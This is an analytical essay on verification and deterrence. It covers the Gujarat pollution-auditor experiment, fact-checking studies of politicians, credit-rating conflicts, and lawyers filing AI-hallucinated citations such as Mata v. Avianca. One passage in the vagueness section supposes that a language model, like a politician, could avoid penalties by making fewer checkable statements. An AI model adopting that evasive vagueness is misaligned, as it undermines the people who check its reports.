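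In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required the most polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the research described below. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator.

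An auditor who filed false reports could lose his licence, so the penalty, F, was large. But the regulator hardly ever checked his readings, so p was close to zero. He also had much to gain by lying, because a factory could replace an auditor who reported a violation, and a reputation for leniency could bring him new clients.

The low prices of audits suggest that many auditors were not taking measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly 800 dollars. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the business said a report could be bought for 10,000. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use, and the factories then asked the court to scrap the audits because the regulator was not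 using them.

### The experiment

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new arrangement, which ran in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid him 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever he reported. Engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would choose. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the last quarter 35,000.

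Late in the second year, the colleges made unannounced visits to factories in both groups. The table compares the colleges' readings with the auditors', using Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |

The new arrangement therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percentage points to about 5.

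The auditors had been lying about airborne particles, probably by making up plausible figures. Under the old arrangement, they put 73 percent of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7 percent above it. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. If factories had been aiming just below the limit to save money, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. Factories also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day, but that is unlikely to have put so many just below the limit. The auditors also seem to have overstated the pollution from some very clean factories, perhaps because inventing an ordinary reading was cheaper than documenting a very low one.

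The regulator could learn almost nothing from these reports. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the limit for particles, but only 41 percent were. Even if auditors never reported a compliant factory as over the limit, a favourable report raised the chance that a factory was compliant only from 41 percent to 44 percent (41/93). For all pollutants together, a favourable report raised that chance from 56 percent to at most 66 percent under the old arrangement, and from 62 percent to at most 92 percent under the new one.

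### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. On average it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. But nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution alone was small enough to be due to chance.

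The share of readings within the limit also barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The average reduction depends heavily on a few of these factories. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings lowers the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because the factories concerned had a history of violations and the readings were probably genuine.

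An honest report put the dirtiest factories at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10 percent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor was honest.

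The new arrangement also didn't make factories more likely to submit a report. Roughly three in ten in each group filed none, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that the non-filers under the old arrangement included some of the worst polluters.

### Which change made the auditors honest?

Because the researchers chose the factories at random, they can be fairly confident that the package as a whole made the auditors more truthful. They cannot say how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new arrangement got every part. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and thought some would not work alone. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not have afforded to take the measurements. An auditor given only higher pay could have kept the extra money or handed some of it back to the factory, and one who faced only re-checks would still have had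 to compete for clients who wanted lenient reports.

The improvement does not seem to come from better auditors joining the experiment. Many audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Extra income also does not seem to have made the auditors more conscientious in general, since that should have improved their work under both arrangements.

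Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus mattered. The pollution that auditors reported under the new arrangement had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began at the start of the second year. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so anything else that changed for those factories at that point could have caused the jump.

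The bonus cannot be the whole explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor spent about 26,000 rupees more to take real measurements than to invent them, but lost only 17,500 if his pay fell from the highest level to the lowest. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have kept inventing measurements. Auditors also reported more pollution from the start of the new arrangement, when nobody had announced a penalty for inaccuracy. They may have feared losing their licences or future assignments.

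The auditors also had less to gain by lying. A factory could no longer dismiss an auditor or withhold his pay, so unless it bribed him, he gained only what he saved by skipping measurements. Unlike the old English ban on interested witnesses, random assignment lowers G without excluding the people who know most.

### Who checks the re-checker?

If an auditor might lie, so might the college that re-checks his work, and so might anyone who re-checks the college. This looks like an endless series of checks, but checking a random sample at each stage keeps the cost down. Suppose a regulator re-checks a fifth of all audits, then a fifth of those re-checks, and so on. For every 100 audits, the extra visits come to

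20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 25.

Even an endless series would increase the number of visits by only a quarter. In practice the regulator can stop after the second stage, when only four audits in 100 are left and a senior official could attend those visits.

Re-checking a small sample of readings can deter an auditor from falsifying any of them, provided he cannot predict which ones will be chosen. Suppose he would lose 200,000 rupees of future work if a re-check exposed him. With a 20 percent chance of a re-check, a false report would cost him 40,000 rupees on average, so a factory would have to offer him more than that. If he knew which fifth of his readings the college would re-check, he could measure those honestly and falsify the rest for a much smaller bribe.

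The series can also stop at someone who gains nothing from a false report. The colleges in Gujarat audited a different class of factory, so they had no clients among the factories in the experiment. They might still have taken bribes, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers could begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than two years.

A factory's pollution may change in the ten days between an audit and its re-check, so one mismatch does not prove that the auditor lied. The researchers therefore averaged the differences across several pollutants before ranking the auditors for their bonuses.

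### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict of interest. The issuer, the company or bank selling the debt, usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main reason to trust the agencies was their reputation. If investors stopped believing an agency's ratings, issuers would have no reason to buy them. Because there were only a few large agencies, each had a lot of future business to lose.

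The weakness in this argument is that issuers, not investors, choose the agency. An agency that gives a poor rating may lose the client immediately, but investors may not discover an overly generous rating for years.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this conflict affected ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both results are what one would expect if the agencies favoured paying clients.

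In 2008, the credit-rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This protects an agency's fee for the current rating, but an issuer who dislikes the result can still use another agency next time. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat who were known for accuracy could charge more, perhaps because some factories wanted a report that the regulator would believe. Such factories were evidently too few to keep the other auditors honest.

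A paid checker's report is therefore informative if he is paid enough to find out the truth and would not gain by misreporting it. If he would gain, the deterrence condition must hold for him too. The listener also needs to know who chose him and who could expose him, whether he is auditing a factory, a bank or an AI developer.

### What became of the reform

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's approval, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to factories at random, and the regulator has fixed their fees in advance. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. 3ie found that as of 2019, officials were only scrutinising the written reports, and nobody was re-measuring the pollution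 on site. These checks were unlikely to catch an auditor who invented plausible figures.

The experiment therefore does not show how well the system that Gujarat adopted works, because the experiment's results came from a package that included re-measurement. The best later evidence is *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). It examined audits of 26 industrial sites from 2017 to 2019 and found that their data did not match the regulator's inspections or the readings from continuous monitors. The sites were power stations, refineries and other large plants, unlike the mostly small textile factories in the experiment. CAG does not say whether the auditors had understated the pollution. Some of the errors look like incompetence, since only six of the audit reports calculated total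 air emissions and five of those got them wrong.

CAG also found that the public could not see the audit reports, so people living near a factory could not compare them with what they saw or smelled. The regulator itself was also collecting fewer samples per permit. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had granted more than tripled, while the number of samples rose by only a quarter.

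Pollution regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. Neither state had a system of private auditors to build on, and as of 2019 their factories only had to certify their own compliance once a year.

India has since adopted national rules for private environmental auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says the rules provide for assigning auditors at random and are meant to supplement state regulators' work. In January 2026, the environment ministry changed its guidelines to let registered private auditors visit factories and verify compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden*, environmentalists worry that this could give industry a free rein. Random assignment addresses part of that worry, but the Gujarat experiment gives no reason to expect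 the same results unless someone also re-measures a sample of the pollution.

Three of the four economists have since worked with colleagues on trials that depend less on auditors. In Surat, factories installed devices that continuously send readings of their particle emissions to the regulator. About half the factories, chosen at random, joined a market where they could trade permits to pollute. J-PAL reports that these factories cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent compared with the rest. A factory can't change the readings by persuading an auditor to be lenient, but it might tamper with its device, so somebody still has to inspect the devices.

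## Politicians warned that fact-checkers are watching

When inspectors in Gujarat found a factory polluting heavily, the regulator could cut off its electricity. The state seldom punishes politicians for false claims unless they make them under oath, so any penalty has to come from voters, journalists and colleagues who learn that the claim was false.

Fact-checking organisations make it more likely that people will learn this. In the United States, PolitiFact and its partner newsrooms rate politicians' statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Much of the research on these ratings is about whether they correct voters' beliefs. The ratings could also deter false statements, if politicians who fear a bad rating take more care over what they say.

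### Letters to state legislators

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested this on 1,169 legislators in nine states where PolitiFact had a partner. In the months before the November 2012 election, they divided the legislators at random into three groups of about 390:

- The first group received three letters warning them about fact-checkers. The letters pointed out that PolitiFact was active in their state, described what a bad rating could do to their reputation and their chances of re-election, and included two sample "Pants on Fire" verdicts.
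- A placebo group received letters about a study of politicians' accuracy, with no mention of fact-checking. This showed whether legislators were simply reacting to the researchers' attention.
- A control group received nothing.

The researchers could not check everything the legislators said, so they counted public criticism. They recorded whether PolitiFact rated any of a legislator's statements "Half True" or worse. A research assistant who did not know which legislators had received the warning also searched news articles and blogs for cases where someone had questioned the accuracy of a legislator's claim. The placebo letters made no significant difference, so the table combines the placebo and control groups.

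| Outcome, 24 August to 6 November 2012 | Warned | Not warned | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
| Accuracy questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

The warning seems to have more than halved the criticism, but the evidence is weak. If the warned legislators had attracted criticism at the same rate as the others, about 11 of them would have been criticized instead of 5, so the result depends on about six people. The p-values also count only differences in the predicted direction. Doubling the last p-value to count both directions gives 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

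Legislators who were warned did not appear in the news less often, so they had probably not stopped talking. But Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that these legislators may have made fewer specific claims.

The real risk of a bad rating was small for everyone, and the letters did not change it. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during those eleven weeks and gave 18 of those 26 a bad rating. Suppose a false claim wins a legislator 200 votes and has a one percent chance of leading to a bad rating. By the deterrence condition, he would have to lose almost 20,000 votes from the rating, which may be more than he receives in total. If the letters made legislators more careful, they may have done so by making a small risk seem larger.

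### Italian politicians after a fact-check

The closest thing to a replication tested real fact-checks instead of warnings. For *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, and followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had said something incorrect the week before, and then one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. The researchers also advertised each fact-check online in the area around parliament so other politicians would know about it.

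The ten politicians who went through this made fewer incorrect statements for up to eight weeks afterwards, a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked people who had just made an error. To see how much, they repeated the analysis 1,100 times, each time pretending that Pagella Politica had checked other politicians who were eligible in the same weeks. These politicians also improved on average, but by less than half as much, and none of the repetitions produced as large a drop as the real fact-checks.

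The politicians made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of them could not be verified. The number of correct statements stayed about the same, so the politicians were not replacing incorrect statements with correct ones. For example, a politician who has said that crime doubled can say next time that nobody feels safe any more. Fact-checkers cannot show that this is false, so a penalty for lying cannot deter it.

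Most political speech is already unverifiable. Mattozzi and colleagues examined 62,918 statements by 86 politicians across their experiment, a pilot study and an observational study. Only 2,257 of the statements, fewer than 4 percent, were verifiable, and about a fifth of those were incorrect.

The researchers doubt that the fact-checks worked by pointing out honest mistakes, because politicians who had already received a bad fact-check in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the others. They suggest that each further exposure harms a politician more than the last, perhaps because voters or party leaders lose patience. But the comparison included only ten politicians, so this is little more than a guess.

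Neither experiment shows how politicians would behave if there were no fact-checkers. All the legislators and members of parliament already ran some risk of being fact-checked, and the experiments made some of them more aware of it.

### Do voters punish the speaker?

An unfavorable fact-check loses a politician votes only if voters hear about it, believe it and hold it against him. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments on this from the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. The researchers questioned the same people more than once to see whether any effects lasted. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but barely changed their attitudes.

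Even the improvement in beliefs may be brief. The article originally reported that it was still detectable after more than two weeks, but the *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdrew that claim and kept only the finding for one week. If that is typical, a fact-check published a month before an election may have little effect on what voters believe when they vote.

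Other studies have found a penalty. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025), a preprint about false claims on abortion, reports three studies in which fact-checks made people think less of the political figures who made the claims. In a British experiment, *Would I lie to you?*, people felt less warmly towards politicians from their own party, and were less willing to vote for them, after reading a mix of true and false statements with fact-checks, even when half of the statements were accurate.

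Researchers showed these participants the fact-checks, but many voters never see one. A voter may also think less of a politician and still vote for him. Suppose she prefers her party's candidate to his opponent by ten points on some scale, and learning that he lied reduces that lead to eight. She still votes for him. He loses only the voters who preferred him by less than two points, and in a safe district there may be too few of them to change the result.

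Besides elections, politicians can lose the chance of promotion within the party or of higher office, as Nyhan and Reifler mention and Mattozzi and colleagues do too. Party leaders deciding whom to promote can choose among several candidates from the same party, so a bad fact-check may matter more to them than to a loyal voter. This might explain why politicians respond to fact-checks that have little effect on the public.

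### How checking could lead to more lies

So far, checking has either reduced lying or had no effect on it. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Ederer and Min (2022) describe conditions under which checking leads to more lies. In their example, politicians always want war, but war is not always good for the voters, who decide whether to support it.

Suppose war is possible on 300 occasions. It would be good for voters on 100 of them and bad on 200, and voters support a war if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If politicians called every war good, voters would ignore them and oppose every war. Politicians do better by calling all 100 good wars and 100 of the bad ones good, and admitting that the other 100 are bad. A war they call good then has an even chance of being good, so voters support it.

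Now suppose that fact-checkers expose one lie in five. If politicians still tell 100 lies, the fact-checkers catch 20 and voters believe the other 80. A claim that has not been exposed is then true 100 times out of 180, which is more often than voters require, so politicians can lie more and still be believed. If they tell 125 lies, the fact-checkers catch 25 and voters believe 100. An unexposed claim is again true half the time, and voters support as many bad wars as before.

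| Share of lies exposed | Bad wars that politicians call good | Lies exposed | Bad wars that voters support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Once fact-checkers expose half of the lies, politicians are already lying about every bad war, so they cannot offset better checking by lying more often. Any further improvement in checking therefore helps voters. Under Ederer and Min's formulas, voters would support only 50 bad wars if fact-checkers exposed 80 percent of lies.

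The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that politicians can commit in advance to a certain rate of lying, and that voters know this rate. A party with a long-standing reputation for exaggerating by a known amount might come close to meeting this assumption. Without such a commitment, a politician facing a bad war would always be tempted to call it good, and voters would take this into account. Ederer and Min show that better lie detection always helps voters in this case. They also describe a model by Dziuda and Salas that has no commitment, in which better detection makes speakers more truthful.

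Partial commitment can be enough, though. If fact-checkers expose one lie in five, the result holds as long as politicians are bound by their chosen rate at least 37.5 percent of the time.

The second assumption is that a politician who is caught loses only the argument about that war. Suppose he also faces a penalty each time he is caught. Under the deterrence condition, a 20 percent chance of exposure deters him only if the penalty outweighs the value of four wars to him. A smaller penalty would reduce his average gain from each lie but not eliminate it, so he would still tell 125 lies.

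Ederer and Min note that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose during his first presidency as fact-checking increased. That fits their model, but the causation could run the other way, since a president who makes more false claims gives fact-checkers more to do. In the Italian experiment, by contrast, politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a fact-check. This suggests that exposure does more harm to real politicians than losing them one argument, but it does not refute the model, which is about a general improvement in checking.

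### Vaguer statements

Politicians might also respond to better checking by saying less. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models a leader addressing a large audience in which each person can make an effort to find out the truth, which is easier for some than for others. Any verifiable claim the leader makes must be true, but he can also stay silent or use a vague label. The paper concludes that when checking becomes easier, he makes his public statements less informative to avoid the scrutiny that bold claims attract.

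The conclusion requires that the leader choose in advance how informative his statements will be and that he be able to use vague labels. If he can only present hard evidence or stay silent, the authors say that easier checking could make the public either better or worse informed. They also cite a model by Matysková and Montes with a single listener, in which the speaker may give her more information so that she won't investigate for herself.

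The paper's argument is also open to doubt. In its formulas, a listener gains most from checking when a statement leaves her most uncertain, so vague statements should attract the most scrutiny. The leader's average payoff is also highest when the public knows the truth. The proofs of the main results are only sketches, and it is not clear that they overcome these difficulties.

The Italian result is better evidence that checking encourages vagueness, and the deterrence condition explains it more simply. If only checkable statements can lead to a penalty, any speaker, whether a politician or a language model, can reduce the risk of a penalty by making fewer of them. Voters would then hear fewer falsehoods but learn no more than before. Fact-checkers could report which politicians avoid giving figures, though shaming someone for vagueness is harder than shaming them for a false number.

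### Fact-checks and notes on social media

Social media companies can attach a correction to a false statement, so readers do not have to look for it. In an experiment reported in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022), participants could share false political statements on their own Facebook pages. Those who saw a fact-check, or could choose to see one, shared about 45 percent fewer of them. Less sharing reduces what a speaker gains from a lie, even if people who read the correction think no less of him.

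In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States. It planned to use notes written by users instead, as the social network X already did. On X, users propose notes and rate one another's, and a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Boudreau and McCubbins's maths students used a similar rule when they believed two opposing experts who gave the same answer. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree protects readers from one-sided notes and leaves no single checker to bribe or pressure. But these people are least likely to agree about the most divisive claims, which may be the ones that politicians gain most from making, so notes on those claims may appear late or not at all.

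A delayed note prevents fewer shares because most shares happen soon after a post appears. Suppose a false post would be shared 10,000 times without a note, and the note arrives after 8,000 of those shares. If it cuts the remaining shares by 45 percent, it prevents 900, or 9 percent of the total. A note attached from the start would have prevented 4,500.

Users may also be less accurate than professionals. Mattozzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Godel and co-authors in which trained fact-checkers tended to judge news stories better than crowds did. But a crowd can look at far more posts than a few newsrooms can, so it might still catch more falsehoods in total.

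Meta's decision also shows how much professional fact-checkers can depend on the companies whose platforms they check. Pagella Politica is independent of parties and media groups but earns most of its income by selling content and services to others, including Facebook. A politician cannot fire a fact-checker the way a factory in Gujarat could fire its auditor, but a platform that pays for fact-checks can stop paying. Professionals would then check fewer statements, and the expected penalty for a false one would fall even if voters cared about the truth as much as before.

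## AI-written text with checkable sources: court filings and search answers

Legal citations are much easier to check than the Italian politicians' statements, of which fact-checkers could verify fewer than one in twenty. Each citation names a court and a year, and usually a page in a published series, so anyone with a legal database can look it up in a minute or two. The lawyer who signs the filing also answers to the court for it. Despite these safeguards, lawyers have repeatedly cited cases that a language model invented since 2023. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations, and they can occur without anything like an intention to deceive.

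Search engines and chatbots now answer many questions with AI-written text that links to its sources. Readers can check these claims too, but they aren't fined if they don't.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what they did next.

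Steven Schwartz did the research. His firm worked mainly in state courts, and its database gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then asked for cases that supported the argument. It generated summaries of cases that did not exist.

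On 1 March 2023, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies or have the suit dismissed.

The lawyers responded on 25 April with excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a suit over George Varghese's death and turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight. The appeals court named in the decision confirmed that it was not genuine. Schwartz had already searched for the full text and found nothing. He did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him.

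Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, as ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported. They also had to write to each judge whom the excerpts falsely named as an author. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean in March or April.

Schwartz testified that he had not believed ChatGPT could make up cases. If that was true on 1 March, no penalty would have deterred him, because he did not think he was risking one. By 25 April he knew that he, his opponents and the judge had all failed to find some of the cases he had cited. Submitting the excerpts anyway was much closer to an ordinary lie, and it had very little chance of success.

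Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and got the reply that it was and that he could find it on two commercial legal databases. This reply was almost worthless as evidence, because a system that had invented the case could just as easily generate a false confirmation. His own failed search for the case was much better evidence of whether it existed.

### Ayinde v. Haringey

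In the best-known English case, a barrister in the last months of her training signed a High Court pleading that relied on five non-existent cases. According to 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers that represented the law centre involved, the judge ordered both her and the centre to pay the other side's wasted costs. He also reported them to their regulators.

A higher panel then considered what else to do, together with a second case. Sharp (2025) delivered its judgment on both, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, on 6 June. In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and others. Mondaq's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* reports that his side cited 45 cases, of which 18 did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, although clients normally rely on their lawyers to know the law. His solicitor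 had relied on that research, and the judge was relying on the solicitor.

The panel decided against contempt proceedings. But it concluded that issuing guidance to lawyers was not enough, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had.

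This puts pressure on people who have more reason to worry than any one drafter. If one in a hundred unchecked briefs contains an invented case, a lawyer who writes a single brief may well take the risk. But a managing partner whose firm files 200 unchecked briefs a year faces an 87 percent chance that at least one contains an invented case.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries. Most of them, 885, involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025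 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Courts have treated these lawyers very differently. The table draws on Vaquill's summaries, National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

| Case | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 in penalties and fees, the largest American figure involving a lawyer |
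| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | February and October 2026 | The client lost the case by default, and the lawyer owed $38,878 in fees |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer and six months' suspension from practice before the court |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Dec v. Mullin* | March 2026 | A reprimand |

Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is 3,000 dollars.

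The rising count does not show that these penalties are failing, because lawyers may also be filing more briefs prepared with AI. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 such briefs in one year and 2 percent contain an invented case. The next year they file 100,000, and 0.5 percent do. The number of bad briefs rises from 200 to 500, even though the rate falls by three quarters. Nobody knows the real figures, and Charlotin notes that his database does not track every fake citation or use of AI in court.

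A falling case count would not show that penalties work either. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he credits mostly to better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a report in *Nature* that supports his explanation, although the underlying analysis had not been peer reviewed and covered academic references, not legal ones. If he is right, lawyers may be checking their citations no more than before.

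The fall may also be partly due to late recording. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, but only 117 of all the recorded cases date from the fourth quarter, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older ones. More additions could raise the third-quarter figure. The errors are also changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements of law. False quotations are harder to catch than invented cases, which a search exposes immediately, because somebody has to open the real case and look for the words.

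### Why lawyers skip the check

A lawyer who files an unchecked brief usually isn't lying, so what he gains is the time he saves. Let q be the chance that the brief contains an invented case, p the chance that somebody exposes it, L what exposure would cost him, and C the cost of checking. Checking pays when

qpL > C.

Suppose checking takes two hours, worth 600 dollars to him. Exposure is 80 percent likely and would cost him 50,000 dollars in fines, fees and lost clients. Checking is then worthwhile if q is above 1.5 percent. But a lawyer who thinks q is zero, as Schwartz claimed he did, has no reason to check, however large L is.

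*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such overconfidence is common. In its experiment, participants read transcripts of an old television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and tried to identify the real one. They then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. One adviser was right only 20 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Participants who did not know this did worse with its advice than they had done alone, because they expected too much of it. When the researchers disclosed its accuracy, participants relied on it less and the harm disappeared. The participants were not lawyers and faced no sanction, but they earned money for correct answers.

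Lawyers may be especially confident in products made for them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and co-authors, which found that AI legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. At those rates, the lawyer in the example should clearly check.

Some lawyers may not have known that courts punish invented citations. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the mistake, but he later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Ignorance cannot explain why some lawyers did it again after a warning. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, an Alabama lawyer promised a court it would not happen again, then filed more false citations.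 The lawyer in *Flycatcher* cited another invented case while the court was still deciding what to do about the earlier ones.

Time pressure raises C, and it probably matters to a lawyer with a deadline that evening. But the *Flycatcher* lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review without looking up the cases, which suggests that he was willing to make an effort but misjudged what counted as a check.

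People without a lawyer have no licence or clients to lose, so L is smaller for them, and many have no legal database, so C is larger. Unsurprisingly, they make up most of the American entries, although nobody knows how many people without a lawyer use AI.

Exposure is also less certain than it looks. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the opposing lawyers missed two invented cases, and the judges criticised them for it. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia trial judge who sided with a party that had apparently relied on invented cases, in an order that an appeals court then vacated. Some judges have introduced inventions themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court's order that cited a non-existent decision after a law clerk used AI, and an Oklahoma judge who admitted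 something similar. Inventions that everybody misses never enter the database, so nobody can calculate p from it.

Courts are often more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a smaller sanction on a more forthcoming lawyer. This leniency gives a lawyer who discovers an invented case in his filing a good reason to correct it. But it also reduces L for a lawyer deciding whether to check, because he can expect a lighter penalty if he apologises promptly. Courts could encourage both checking and correction by always making the lawyer pay for the time he wasted for his opponents, and adding a much larger penalty if he conceals the problem.

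### Search answers and their links

The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior English prosecutor had cited a case that did not exist to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. Millions of people read such responses every day, with no opposing lawyer to check them for mistakes.

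The largest test of how well AI assistants report the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and their journalists assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

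These journalists knew the subject well, but they may have judged strictly because their employers compete with AI assistants for readers. The answers date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. However, the progress that *Nature* reported was in reducing references to works that don't exist. A news answer can link to a real article that doesn't support the claim, and a reader will notice only if she opens the article.

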